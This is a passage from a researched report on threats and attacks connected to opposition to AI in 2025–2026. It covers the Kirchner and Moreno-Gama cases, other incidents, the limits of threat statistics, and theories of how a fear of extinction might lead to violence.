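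This is much weaker than what the police and OpenAI heard. As the information passed from caller to dispatcher to company, a worry that Kirchner might buy a weapon may have become a report that he had bought one. One of the callers may also have known something that Stop AI's leaders did not. Only the recordings of the calls could settle the matter. If Kirchner said only that nonviolence had failed, his words may not have been a threat, though OpenAI could hardly have known that on the day.

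### Kirchner since November 2025

Police were still searching for Kirchner in December 2025, according to a *San Francisco Standard* report that Techdirt cites. Goldman described him as missing in April 2026, as did Kahan in July, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*. In the first weeks of his disappearance, Kaufmyn and another friend suspected that he was camping somewhere. Stop AI feared that he might be a danger to himself and others. None of these reports mentions an attack by him, or any charge over the alleged assault or alleged threats.

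Goldman reported that Reichstadter, one of Kirchner's codefendants, went to the county jail in early December 2025 for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay off OpenAI's premises. In August 2026, International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reported that Kaufmyn, another codefendant, was in jail for locking OpenAI's doors. The door-locking case may be the one in which Kirchner failed to appear.

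Little is known about what Kirchner read. Writing about the movement in general rather than Kirchner, Kahan says that activists are deeply influenced by Yudkowsky's thought experiments, and also mentions Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% risk that AI will destroy humanity. Stop AI took many of its tactics from *The Methods of Nonviolent Action*, a 1973 book by Gene Sharp that covers sit-ins, obstruction and deliberately seeking imprisonment. Kirchner may have read the book, which argues at length for the nonviolent strategy he reportedly gave up.

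People around Kirchner had noticed the strain before November. Friends called him hotheaded and dogmatic, but said they had believed his many public commitments to nonviolence. One fellow activist sometimes urged him to tone things down. She had protested against nuclear proliferation as a young woman and become deeply depressed by people's indifference, so she recognized some of what he was going through. An adviser to Stop AI later wrote about feeling responsible for not realizing he could go so far.

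### The attack on Altman's home

The most detailed public account of the Moreno-Gama case is FBI agent Alexis Villalobos's sworn statement in *Criminal Complaint* (2026). Villalobos wrote it three days after the attack to obtain an arrest warrant, and included only the facts needed to show probable cause.

By this account, Moreno-Gama traveled from Texas to San Francisco and threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Altman's home at about 3:37 a.m. on April 10, 2026. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate but injured nobody. At about 5:00 a.m. he arrived at OpenAI's headquarters and hit the glass doors with a chair. Security guards said he told them he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, fuel, a lighter and a document on him. He was in custody when gunfire broke out near Altman's home two days later.

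*Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that the complaint does not name Altman or OpenAI, but that both confirmed they were the targets. Villalobos identified Moreno-Gama as the person on surveillance video from both places. Police arrested him at the headquarters, so his presence there is well established, but the claim that he threw the Molotov cocktail remains an allegation until a court rules on it. In public, his lawyer, deputy public defender Diamond Ward, has mainly disputed his intentions and the seriousness of the crime, not whether police arrested the right man.

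### What Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote

The document police found had three parts. The first, headed "Your Last Warning", carried Moreno-Gama's name. In it he wrote that he had "killed /attempted to kill" Altman, and that he had to "lead by example" if he was going to call on others to kill. He listed names and addresses that apparently belonged to chief executives, board members and investors of AI companies. Prosecutors say he also asked readers to join his movement (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026).

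Moreno-Gama called the second part "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction". The third was a letter for Altman to read "if you make it". In it, he wrote that he would take Altman's survival as "a sign from the divine to redeem yourself". On the day of the attack, he seems to have emailed a similar version of the document to people at his former college in Texas.

These writings are the main evidence that fear of extinction moved him to act. They also matter legally, because attempted murder in California requires an intent to kill, and the phrase "killed /attempted to kill" suggests that he wrote the text before he knew how the attack would end. But Villalobos wrote only two sentences about the part on extinction, describing it as a discussion of the "purported risk AI poses to humanity". The complaint therefore doesn't include Moreno-Gama's reasoning or name any authors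 he relied on.

A separate source supports the claim that he feared extinction. Longview Investigations, which makes the AI podcast series *The Last Invention*, spoke to him in January 2026, when he was 19. One of the podcast's makers recalled that he was worried about AI and what he saw as humanity's impending extinction. This was before his alleged crimes, so he had no legal reason to present himself as either sincere or ill. The interview shows that he held the belief three months before the attack, but not that the belief was enough to cause it.

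### The charges

San Francisco prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with 11 offenses, listed in the San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026). The alleged victims of the attempted murders are Altman and a security guard at his home, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Federal prosecutors brought two more charges.

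| Court | Place | Charges | Possible sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Altman's home | Two counts of attempted murder, attempted arson, arson of a gate, and four counts of possessing or using an incendiary or destructive device | 19 years to life for the state charges |
| California | OpenAI's headquarters | Attempted criminal threats, attempted arson of an occupied building, and possession of a flammable substance | Included above |
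| Federal | Both | Attempted damage and destruction of property by means of explosives | 5 to 20 years |
| Federal | Both | Possession of an unregistered firearm | Up to 10 years |

The federal firearm charge could rest on an incendiary device, which counts as a "firearm" under the law that Villalobos cites. The complaint does not list a gun among the items that police found at the headquarters. However, the San Francisco District Attorney alleges that Moreno-Gama traveled from Texas with a gun, ammunition, a knife and a list of targets. Because setting fire to a gate does not require a gun, this allegation would strengthen the argument that he planned to kill if prosecutors can prove it.

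Several reports also overstated what federal prosecutors had said about terrorism. Craig Missakian, the US attorney in San Francisco, said his office would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had acted to change public policy or coerce officials. The Associated Press quoted him without the condition. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reported that prosecutors were already treating the attack as domestic terrorism. Neither federal charge is a terrorism offense. An appeal for others to join a movement might be evidence of a political aim, but the letter to Altman reads more like an attempt to punish or convert one man.

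### The defense

At the first hearing, on April 14, Ward told reporters that Moreno-Gama had been going through "an acute mental health crisis" and had a history of autism and mental illness. She said he had been working at a pizzeria and attending community college. She called the case "a property crime at best" and accused prosecutors of exploiting a vulnerable young man's illness to win a billionaire's support. In a statement, Moreno-Gama's parents called him a loving person who had never been arrested and said they had been trying to get him effective treatment. Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, replied that the evidence showed an intent to murder and that it would make no difference if the victim were an ordinary San Franciscan.

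Judge Kenneth Wine found that Moreno-Gama was a danger to the public, kept him in custody, and ordered him to stay away from Altman, OpenAI and other AI executives if he were released. On May 5 Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to attempted murder (Associated Press, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026). Ward again attributed his actions to a mental health crisis "and not any desire to harm", according to Newsday (2026), and the judge granted her request for a mental health evaluation.

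The latest detailed court report is ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), from July 8. The court heard that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a California judge suspends a prosecution so the defendant can get treatment, and may later dismiss the charges. The defense said it was not pursuing diversion for the time being. Ward said Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, at the time of the alleged attack and was now receiving treatment. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19, at which prosecutors would have to show enough evidence to justify a trial. Neither the outcome of that hearing nor any verdict is publicly known.

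His lawyer first described a crisis and later claimed psychosis, a stronger claim that no court has yet tested. His parents' statement that they had sought treatment for him gives it some support. Prosecutors can point to the journey from Texas, the list of names and the prepared document as signs of planning. Matt Cobo, who was then running the FBI's San Francisco office, called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious". But planning does not rule out psychosis, because a person can plan carefully while acting on a delusion.

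Illness does not rule out fear of extinction as a motive either. Moreno-Gama had joined a forum about the dangers of AI two years earlier, so his interest probably began before the acute episode. Fearing extinction from AI is not in itself a sign of psychosis, since many healthy people share that fear. Illness could have changed how certain he was, how soon he expected the disaster, or what he felt entitled to do about it. Nothing made public so far shows which of these happened, if any.

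### What he read, and who heard from him

No public record names a book or article about AI that Moreno-Gama had read. Longview Investigations found that he used the name "Butlerian Jihad" on a Discord server called Stop AI. The phrase comes from Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, where it refers to an ancient war against thinking machines. Goldman mentions *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, a 2024 documentary about AI and extinction, but there is no evidence that Moreno-Gama watched it. *The New Yorker* published a long investigation of Altman and OpenAI days before the attack, but nobody has shown that Moreno-Gama read it.

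He had limited contact with PauseAI. The group said that he joined its public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. It said that none contained an explicit call to violence, although one was flagged as "ambiguous". Goldman quotes a message from December 3, 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Many campaigners write such things before a march, and the words look sinister mainly in light of what followed. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US said that his involvement went no further than the server and that he had no official role.

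Stop AI said that he introduced himself on its public forum several months before the attack and then asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone answered with a firm yes, and he stopped posting there. The podcast makers found him on the group's server and interviewed him in January, at around the same time.

Several people had therefore seen some of the warning signs. His parents knew that he was ill, someone at Stop AI knew that he wanted to discuss violence, and the podcast makers had heard his views on extinction. If the remark about "Luigi'ing" chief executives came from their interview, they had also heard him mention killing. There is no public report that any of them contacted the police before April 10, or that they knew of one another. What each knew would have been weak evidence by itself that he was planning an attack. The people at his former college may have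 had the most explicit warning, but he sent it on the day of the attack.

### What the two cases have in common

Both men feared extinction from AI well before the events that made them known, and both seem to have grown impatient with peaceful campaigning. Kirchner reportedly said that nonviolence was not working, and Moreno-Gama wrote that it was "time to actually act". Both directed their anger at OpenAI. Each also seems to have been in distress, although a lawyer has described psychosis only in Moreno-Gama's case. Kirchner's friends described him as afraid and exhausted but mentioned no diagnosis.

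As far as anyone has reported, no group directed either of them, so Moreno-Gama would fit the definition of a lone actor if a court convicted him. Kirchner might not, because nobody has established that he planned violence against OpenAI. No evidence has emerged that the two ever spoke. Twelve days after the lockdown, when the news about Kirchner was still fresh, Moreno-Gama posted his message about midnight, but the part that Goldman quotes does not mention Kirchner.

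Kirchner was much more involved in the movement than Moreno-Gama. Kirchner had helped found a group, organized protests and risked prison for blocking a door. His colleagues saw him often enough to notice a change within a day, and they called the police twice in a week. Moreno-Gama was a marginal figure who mostly sent occasional messages from another state. Nobody in either group knew him well enough to tell whether he had asked about violence out of curiosity, to provoke people or because he was planning it.

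Both groups' rules against violence worked as intended, in that Stop AI expelled Kirchner and Moreno-Gama stopped posting on its forum. But the rules also ended most of the contact that might have revealed what either man did next. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's current leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organizing matters all the more because it gives people "something other than violence to do". That may be true for many members, but Kirchner had been organizing nonviolently for nearly two years when he reportedly lost faith in it. Moreno-Gama hardly took part, so his case is weak evidence of whether organizing would have helped him.

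The timing also limits how far news coverage can explain either case. Kirchner was organizing protests by February 2024, and Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's server around then or soon after. Both dates are well before Yudkowsky and Soares's book and Coxon's resignation. The coverage of 2023 may have introduced them to the idea that AI could cause human extinction. Both then spent long periods in online communities where people discussed extinction every day, and they would have met the argument there whether or not the news repeated it.

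## Other threats, their motives and their number

Police, journalists and researchers have described at least 14 other incidents since November 2025 in which someone threatened or attacked people or property connected with AI, or may have done so. Most involved opponents of data centers, anarchists, or people with a personal quarrel. Fear of extinction is not the reported motive in any of the incidents.

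The table includes local officials, power lines and research institutes because much of the violence was aimed at targets other than AI developers. The last column rates the evidence for the motive, which is often weaker than the evidence that the incident happened.

| Motive | Date | Target | Reported grievance | Outcome | Evidence for the motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | April 6, 2026 | Home of an Indianapolis councilman | Note reading "No Data Centers" | 13 shots at the house | Strong |
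| Data centers | Spring 2026 | Township board in Michigan | A large data center project | Treasurer resigned in May | Moderate |
| Data centers, among other causes | June 2026 | Martial arts event at the White House | Corruption, the Epstein files, Israel, data centers' use of water | Five people face charges | Weak for data centers as the main cause |
| Data centers | September 2026 | Mila, a research institute, and an AI company in Montreal | Graffiti reading "burn the data centers" | Broken windows | Moderate |
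| Anarchism | November 2025 | Building site of an AI data center in Meudon, France | Surveillance and the war in Gaza | Arson | Strong |
| Anarchism | January 2026 | Power cables in Berlin | Fossil fuels and AI's use of electricity | 45,000 homes lost power | Strong |
| Anarchism | April 3, 2026 | Unclear | Technological society as a whole | Arrest in Rome | Moderate |
| Anarchism | April 7, 2026 | Building site of a technology center in Pisa, Italy | Links between research and war | Attack with incendiary devices | Strong |
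| Anarchism | April 7, 2026 | Electrical sites near Bourges, France | Links between technology and war | Attack with incendiary devices | Strong |
| Personal dispute | April 2026 | Children of Anthropic employees | An alleged theft | Online threat | Moderate |
| Personal dispute | Unclear | AI company | Customer in Oklahoma wanted a refund | Reported threat | Weak |
| Personal dispute | November 2026 | Anthropic's headquarters | Frustration with a chatbot | Police raid in South Korea | Moderate, apparently a joke |
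| Unknown | April 12, 2026 | Unclear, near Sam Altman's home | None | Two arrests | None |
| Unknown | April 15, 2026 | Anthropic executive | None | No arrest | None |

### Two unexplained incidents in San Francisco

Many people heard that attackers had struck Altman's home twice in three days. In *OpenAI CEO's home struck by gunfire, days after Molotov cocktail attack* (2026), ABC News cited police for its account of the second attack. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) also described two attacks in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*, but wrote that it was unclear whether the people in the second case had targeted Altman.

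The San Francisco Police Department's announcement, *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026), is much more cautious. It describes "possible shots fired" early on April 12 and a car that passed a residence at around that time, but does not mention Altman or give a motive. Officers arrested a 25-year-old woman and a 23-year-old man, seized three guns, and booked both for negligently firing a gun. The police did not book them for shooting at an inhabited house, a separate and more serious offense in California.

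An OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News (2026) the next day that the incident had no connection to Altman and that nothing suggested anyone had targeted his home. Guards at the property had reported hearing a shot, so the company was not relying only on the police. There is no public report of whether prosecutors charged either person. The current evidence does not support counting this as an attack on an AI executive, let alone one motivated by fear of AI.

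On April 15 a man in the lobby of Anthropic's office showed a security guard an envelope marked with the name of a top executive. He said the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone, according to records reviewed for *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026). Nobody was hurt, and police made no arrest. The man may have been disguising a threat as a warning, passing on something he had heard, or describing a delusion. Five days after the firebombing, the guard had to take the man's words seriously whatever the explanation, but they do not establish that he wanted to harm anyone.

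### Personal disputes

The most gruesome reported threat seems to have come from a rejected job applicant. Ellis and colleagues report that he had applied to Anthropic under a false name and in April allegedly posted a threat to skin employees' children, as "punishment" for what he said was a theft by the company. The reported part of his complaint does not mention the future of humanity. The threat was aimed at the families of ordinary staff, who do not appear on lists of endangered executives.

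In another case, a customer in Oklahoma wanted a refund. Some angry customers also threaten banks, airlines and telephone companies, so an AI developer with many subscribers would receive some threats like this even if nobody had ever suggested that AI was dangerous.

The most recent case began in November 2026, when a South Korean man told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that he would blow up the company's California headquarters. Police raided his home. He had apparently been joking after Claude's answers frustrated him, according to Digital Journal's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026), but his words still count as a threat.

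### Data centers

Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026) reports that someone fired at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilman, after he had voted for a data center in his district, and left a note explaining the attack under his doormat. Nobody in the family worked for an AI company. Kantrowitz (2026) described twelve holes in the front door and bullets that landed a few steps from where Gibson's eight-year-old son had been playing the day before.

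Jennifer Zink, the treasurer of Saline Township in Michigan, resigned in May because of what she called death threats about a data center for Stargate, a building program by OpenAI and the software company Oracle. The township board had voted against rezoning farmland for the project, but construction went ahead after a legal settlement, and residents tried to recall board members. In one message the Miami Herald mentions, the sender hoped board members would die of Lyme disease. That is abuse but not a death threat, though Zink may have received other messages that were death threats.

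The alleged plot against the White House event had only a loose connection to data centers. Prosecutors say that one suspect, a 19-year-old, had joined an online group whose members complained about corruption, the Epstein files and "data centers taking up all the water in communities". His mother alerted the police four days before the event, and five people now face charges of conspiracy to commit murder. The suspects might have made the same plans without the complaint about data centers.

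In mid-September, about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at Mila, a large AI research institute in Montreal. Vandals also damaged the building of a nearby AI company. Police questioned a 25-year-old woman and released her without conditions. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) opens with public anxiety about an "AI doomsday" but cites no evidence that the vandals shared it, and the slogan it quotes is about data centers. Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known researchers to warn of extinction from AI, so the institute is an odd target for people who agree with him, although the vandals may not have known or cared.

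### Anarchist attacks in Europe

Recent attacks in Europe have mostly hit buildings and cables, and the attackers have usually explained their reasons in public. Lubrano (2026) lists several in *War Against Technology*. The cell that set fire to the site in Meudon owned by the data center company Equinix accused the company of complicity in surveillance and in genocide in Gaza. The anarchists who claimed the attacks in Pisa and near Bourges, where the electrical sites supply arms factories, also objected to the use of technology in war.

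An anarchist network called the Vulkangruppe, or "volcano group", claimed responsibility for the Berlin blackout, which also cut power to 2,000 businesses. It said it wanted to disrupt the fossil fuel industry and AI's power-hungry data centers to protect the Earth and its inhabitants. In Rome, police arrested a 26-year-old who ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers and allegedly planned terrorism inspired by Ted Kaczynski. The suspect reportedly wanted a return to life before industry.

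Some of these people think that technology threatens humanity. Lubrano considers that belief, and a sense that time is running out, typical of anti-technology extremism. But the harms they describe come from states, armies and companies using machines to control people and damage nature, not from AI escaping human control. An analyst who ignored this difference could wrongly attribute much of Europe's sabotage to fear of human extinction.

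### The share that involves extinction

Adding the Kirchner and Moreno-Gama cases brings the total to 16 incidents. Fear of extinction is the reported motive in two of them, or one in eight. If both unexplained incidents also had that motive, the share would be one in four.

The share also depends on which incidents are counted. Not counting the shots of April 12, six of the 16 incidents involved a threat or attack apparently directed at an AI developer or its staff, and fear of extinction was the reported motive in two of those six. It was the reported motive in only one of the seven cases of deliberate property damage, but that case, the attack on Altman's home, was also one of only two attacks on a person's home. So fear of extinction accounts for a small part of the hostility to AI in general but a larger part of the most serious threats to AI developers. With so few cases, one more could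 noticeably change any of these fractions.

The list is also far from a random sample. Most threats never become public. Ellis and colleagues saw records showing that San Francisco police had responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Journalists also favor famous victims. According to Kantrowitz, the shooting in Indianapolis drew little notice at first, in a week dominated by a ceasefire with Iran. The firebombing four days later made headlines around the world. All five European cases come from an analysis Lubrano published on May 11, so the absence of European cases after April is not evidence that such attacks stopped.

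Research on a much larger number of online posts had similar findings. For *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), the Soufan Center, which studies political violence, collected posts hostile to AI with automated tools and also read posts manually. People mainly complained about the concentration of wealth, indifferent companies and officials, electricity prices, the environment and jobs. A small but growing number of posts were violent, and the most common threat was to sabotage data centers. The center gave no figures for these findings.

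### Liferaft's sevenfold rise

Liferaft, a company that sells online monitoring to corporate security teams, reported a sevenfold rise in online threats between late February and May 2026. The figure is of limited use in judging whether AI companies are in more danger, because online posts are weak evidence of how many people were preparing to act. A sevenfold rise could also mean an increase from 10 posts to 70 or from 1,000 to 7,000. Liferaft's service becomes more attractive as threats increase, although this does not make its count wrong.

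The number of threats found depends on how widely people search for them. A monitoring company that adds websites or search terms will find more threats even if people make no more of them. If it searched twice as many websites, and each had three and a half times as many posts about AI companies, it would find seven times as many threats even if the share of threatening posts stayed the same. Police records have the same problem. The American Prospect reports that Anthropic has begun making routine reports to police departments across the country, so those departments will record threats that the company might once have handled itself or ignored.

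More users mean more threats too. If one user in ten million threatened a company each month, growth from 100 million users to 700 million would raise the number of threats from 10 a month to 70, even though each user was no more likely to make one. User growth could have a large effect over several years, but it can explain only a little of Liferaft's figure, because no large AI company's user base grew sevenfold in three months.

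Coverage probably affected the count more. The attack on Altman's home happened in the middle of the period Liferaft covered, and afterward people discussed it, joked about it and quoted the alleged attacker's words. Software that searches for violent language near a company's name can easily flag such posts as threats, even when they condemn the attack. Other posts approved of the attack, which is disturbing but is not a threat of further violence. The Soufan Center found a "limited but notable" number of these supportive messages, far fewer than after the killing of Brian Thompson.

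Threats probably did increase, but by much less than sevenfold, and data centers probably contributed more than fear of extinction. The Soufan Center separately found more direct threats against people who promote AI, and against officials and companies involved in new data centers. Local disputes over data centers are a plausible reason. An analysis by Data Center Watch, cited in Platformer (2026), found that the number of organized groups opposing data centers had doubled to 833, in 49 states. Nearly all of their members are peaceful, but more disputes give more angry people a reason to write to an official or a company.

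Counts of anti-technology attacks can also be too low, because databases often file them under broader labels, as they did with Kaczynski's. According to Europol, the European Union's police agency, left-wing and anarchist attacks made up 46% of terrorist attacks in Europe in 2023, 26% in 2024 and 36% in 2025. Those percentages don't show how many of the attacks targeted technology.

Relabeling could instead inflate the count of attacks on AI. The Vulkangruppe has attacked railways, power lines and other infrastructure at least 13 times since 2011, and it began long before it had any reason to mention AI data centers. If such groups now add AI to their lists of complaints, analysts may record attacks that would have happened anyway as a wave of attacks on AI.

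### Before or after the coverage?

The biggest wave of coverage about extinction came after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, more than three months after the period Liferaft measured, so it cannot have caused the rise Liferaft found. Half of the 16 incidents took place in April 2026, also well before Coxon's resignation.

Earlier coverage might have contributed to the rise. Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out in September 2025, and several researchers went public with their concerns the following February, shortly before Liferaft's count began to climb. The February warnings fit the timing best, but disputes over data centers were spreading in the same months, and the shooting in Indianapolis and the attack on Altman's home followed in April. Totals for late February and May are not enough to separate these causes. If most of the rise came in March, the attack on Altman's home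 cannot explain it, but if most came after April 10, publicity about the attack becomes the more likely cause.

No more cases like Moreno-Gama's have become public since September. This is rough evidence that coverage of extinction doesn't quickly drive people to violence, because more cases might otherwise have followed Coxon's posts. The vandals in Montreal struck within two weeks of Coxon's resignation, but their known slogan was about data centers, and the South Korean man was annoyed with a chatbot.

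This is only weak evidence that the coverage was harmless, because such cases are so rare. There were two in the ten months before Coxon resigned, and at that rate we would expect about 0.6 in the three months since. If cases occur independently, the chance of seeing none in those three months was better than even at that rate, and would still have been about one in six if the coverage had tripled it. Someone who began to fear extinction in September might also take much longer than three months to act. Moreno-Gama had joined a forum on the subject about two years before his alleged attack.

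Threats and news coverage can also each lead to the other. Attacks produce coverage, and reports on the attack on Altman's home usually explained what the suspect believed about AI. If threats and articles about extinction rose in the same week, a researcher could not tell which had led to the other. Lubrano warns that the attack could inspire imitators. Any imitators might copy the method without fearing AI themselves.

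A convincing study would need to count threats daily, starting before September 2025, with the same sources, search terms and definition of a threat throughout. It would record when each person made the threat, since a company may report it weeks later, and how many posts about AI companies appeared that day. People who did not know the dates would sort the threats by motive. The researchers would also need separate daily counts of articles about extinction, data centers, jobs and the attacks.

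With those records, researchers could compare threats made in the days just before and after an event that outsiders did not expect, such as Coxon's resignation. If threats that mentioned extinction rose within days while threats over refunds and data centers stayed level, coverage would be the likely cause. If threats against executives in other industries also rose, that would suggest that people had become more hostile to business leaders in general. AI developers and the police already hold much of this information, but neither has published figures over time that outsiders could test.

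## How a belief about AI might lead to violence

Almost everyone who expects AI to cause human extinction will never threaten anybody, so researchers of political violence ask what else sets apart the few who do. In their accounts, a person who turns violent usually has a grievance and comes to believe that somebody in particular is responsible, that lawful action is useless and that violence is justified. Most of the evidence comes from studying attackers after their attacks, so it explains past attacks better than it predicts new ones.

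### Three kinds of grievance

*Stop the Machines* (Lubrano, 2025) divides modern opposition to technology into three kinds, according to what people think technology threatens. Material grievances are about livelihoods, such as losing a trade to a machine. Ontological grievances are about people's sense of who they are and their ties to one another and to nature. Existential grievances are about the survival of humanity.

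AI can cause all three kinds of grievance. The truck driver who feared losing his job to self-driving trucks had a material grievance. So do people who struggle to pay rent while hearing promises of a life of ease, a mismatch that the researcher Alex Hanna described to Fortune (2026). An illustrator might have an ontological grievance if she still earned a living but felt that her skill no longer meant anything. One person can hold all three at once. According to GNET (2025), a research network that studies extremism and technology, the anarchist magazine *325* reappeared in 2025 with an issue that presented technology as a material, ontological and existential threat, and AI as its most visible form.

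Lubrano finds the most violent extremism among people with existential grievances, by which he means more than the fear that a future AI will escape human control. The extremists he studies cannot tolerate modern technology as it already exists, and they have given up on regulating it and want to destroy it. They see it as a single "megamachine" in which people are only parts, and they see themselves as defenders of nature or humanity. They expect the existing order to collapse soon and favor leaderless attacks to speed up the collapse.

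Kirchner and Moreno-Gama only partly fit this description. Both reportedly felt that time was running out, but nothing made public suggests that either wanted to abolish industry. Lubrano himself cites the attack on Altman's home as an example of violence by someone without ties to a particular ideology or network.

### Why anger at AI might turn on people

Lubrano cites a 2026 article in a counterterrorism journal that builds on his three categories and applies them to AI. The article sorts grievances by whether they concern the economy, the power of states and institutions, or people's social and personal lives. It puts fear of extinction with grievances about institutions because people with this fear usually also think governments are too slow or too close to the industry to stop the danger.

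The article's main idea is the "accountability gap", in which an automated system harms someone but it is hard to say who caused the harm. For example, when a system turns down a claim for benefits, the official who bought it did not decide that case, and the engineers who built it had never heard of the claimant. The article argues that the injured person may then blame whoever or whatever is visible, such as a chief executive, a local councilor or a data center. It adds that AI is spreading faster than courts, regulators and welfare systems can adapt, so more people have nowhere to take their complaints.

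This explains anger about jobs or benefits better than it explains fear of extinction. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, their leaders are famous, and some of those leaders have said in public that the technology could kill everyone, so someone who fears extinction can easily find a person to blame. The article does identify another difference from other grievances, which is that the harm lies entirely in the future. The fear therefore depends on how credible the warnings seem and on whether the listener thinks anyone can still act on them lawfully.

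The article is theoretical and does not test its claims against a set of cases. It acknowledges that hundreds of millions of people have grievances like these and that only a handful have allegedly attacked anyone. It argues that such grievances are necessary for this kind of violence but far from sufficient. They may not even be necessary for threats in general, since the rejected job applicant and the customer who wanted a refund seem to have had purely personal reasons.

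### From belief to act

The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko distinguish radical opinions from radical actions. Most people with extreme opinions never act on them, and some people who take part in violence had no strong opinions beforehand and joined for a friend, for excitement or to escape their troubles. Another psychologist, Fathali Moghaddam, compares the route to terrorism to a narrowing staircase. Many people on the ground floor feel a sense of injustice, but fewer people reach each higher floor.

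Someone who fears extinction from AI would probably turn to violence only if they were certain the catastrophe was near, blamed a named person for it, had lost hope in lawful remedies, believed violence was morally permissible, and had the means to carry it out. These conditions need not develop in that order, and each can strengthen the others.

How certain people are of an AI disaster, and how soon they expect it, both affect whether the belief leads to violence. Someone who is sure that everyone will die next year cannot reasonably wait for an election or a treaty, as someone who puts the risk at 10% over ten years can. Lubrano argues that apocalyptic thinking creates a sense of urgency and so helps to legitimize violence. Moreno-Gama's message that "we are close to midnight" fits this argument. But many peaceful people are just as certain. Yudkowsky has long been among the most pessimistic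 writers on the subject and has repeatedly opposed violence. The people who came to hear Soares at Harvard put the chance of disaster at about even before he spoke, and presumably returned to their ordinary lives afterward.

Blaming a particular person requires a further belief, because someone can think that AI will kill everyone without thinking that any one executive's choices make much difference. Zvi Mowshowitz draws a similar distinction in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. He defends saying that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, because that is a claim about cause and effect, but he wants campaigners to stop calling developers murderers. The alleged attacker's list of executives, board members and investors is evidence that he had moved from general fear to blaming individuals. Kaczynski did the same when he chose victims to represent a whole system.

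The loss of hope in lawful remedies has the most historical support as a path to violence. The Luddites, skilled English textile workers of the early nineteenth century, first asked for negotiation and regulation, and some began to break machines only after these requests repeatedly failed, according to a Lowy Institute article. In 1977, French police killed one protester and injured about a hundred at a demonstration against a nuclear power station at Creys-Malville, and parts of a mostly peaceful movement then turned to sabotage. *You Can't Trust Violence*, an essay by a campaigner who warned AI companies about Kirchner when he disappeared, suggests that movements generally turn violent because of violent repression, not ideology alone, though it acknowledges American abortion clinic bombers as a counterexample.

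Campaigners against AI have faced arrest for blocking doors, but nothing as severe as the police response at Creys-Malville. Kirchner reportedly gave up on nonviolence while he was free to organize, speak to reporters and defend himself in court. The turn to violence seems to depend on whether a person believes that lawful methods will work in time, and this depends partly on how near the catastrophe seems. To someone who expects catastrophe in two years, a law that takes three years to pass looks useless even if it is certain to pass.

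Moral permission is the belief that hurting someone is allowed, or even required. The clinic bombers believed they were defending unborn children from murder. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a worry that arguments about the high stakes of AI "can be misinterpreted as justification for extreme action". Moreno-Gama allegedly said he had to "lead by example", which suggests that he saw the attack as a duty. The need for moral permission probably stops more people than any other condition, because most people who are certain, angry and hopeless still could not bring themselves to kill a stranger.

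The means to carry out an attack include money, time, the ability to travel and some kind of weapon. Many people already have a weapon, since about a third of American adults own a gun, although Stop AI's leaders doubted that Kirchner could get one.

The evidence for all five conditions has the same weakness. Researchers look back through attackers' lives and find certainty, blame and despair, but they seldom look as closely at people who had the same thoughts and did not become violent. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much any of the conditions raises the risk.

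### Illness, isolation and online groups

Mental illness is more common among terrorists who act alone than among those in groups. A 2015 study by Emily Corner and Paul Gill found a history of mental illness in about 32% of 119 lone actors and about 3% of the members of terrorist groups it examined. Groups may turn away recruits who seem unstable, and journalists may look harder for illness in someone who acted alone, so the true difference could be smaller. Most lone actors in the study had no known mental illness, and the vast majority of people with a mental illness never attack anyone.

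Mental illness could affect any of the five conditions. Depression can make a person lose hope in every remedy. Psychosis can make someone treat a probability as a certainty or believe he has a personal mission. Moreno-Gama was psychotic, according to his lawyer, and allegedly wrote that Altman's survival would be "a sign from the divine". The usual argument about extinction does not rely on God or signs.

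Isolation may matter because friends and relatives often talk people out of extreme conclusions. A person who spends most of the day among strangers discussing extinction loses some of that protection. But an online group can also provide it. For example, a Stop AI member told Moreno-Gama that talk of violence would get him banned.

It is difficult to tell whether a group changes its members or attracts people who already agree with it. Mowshowitz notes that the discussion on PauseAI's Discord server may have affected the suspect, or the suspect may have joined because he was already afraid. The suspect's occasional messages do not show how much he read there.

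Some people who think the fear of extinction is nonsense encourage believers to commit violence. Mowshowitz collected posts in which they tell believers that being peaceful proves they are insincere. One wrote that if believers are unwilling to be violent, "it means they are cowards". These posters probably want to embarrass a political opponent, but an isolated and frightened reader might take the posts literally.

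### The argument for violence

The taunt rests on an argument that *Taking Political Violence Seriously*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, sets out in order to answer it. The essay's author heard a version from a friend. In slightly simplified form, it runs:

1. Developers will build superintelligence.
2. If they build it, the result will almost certainly be terrible for humanity.
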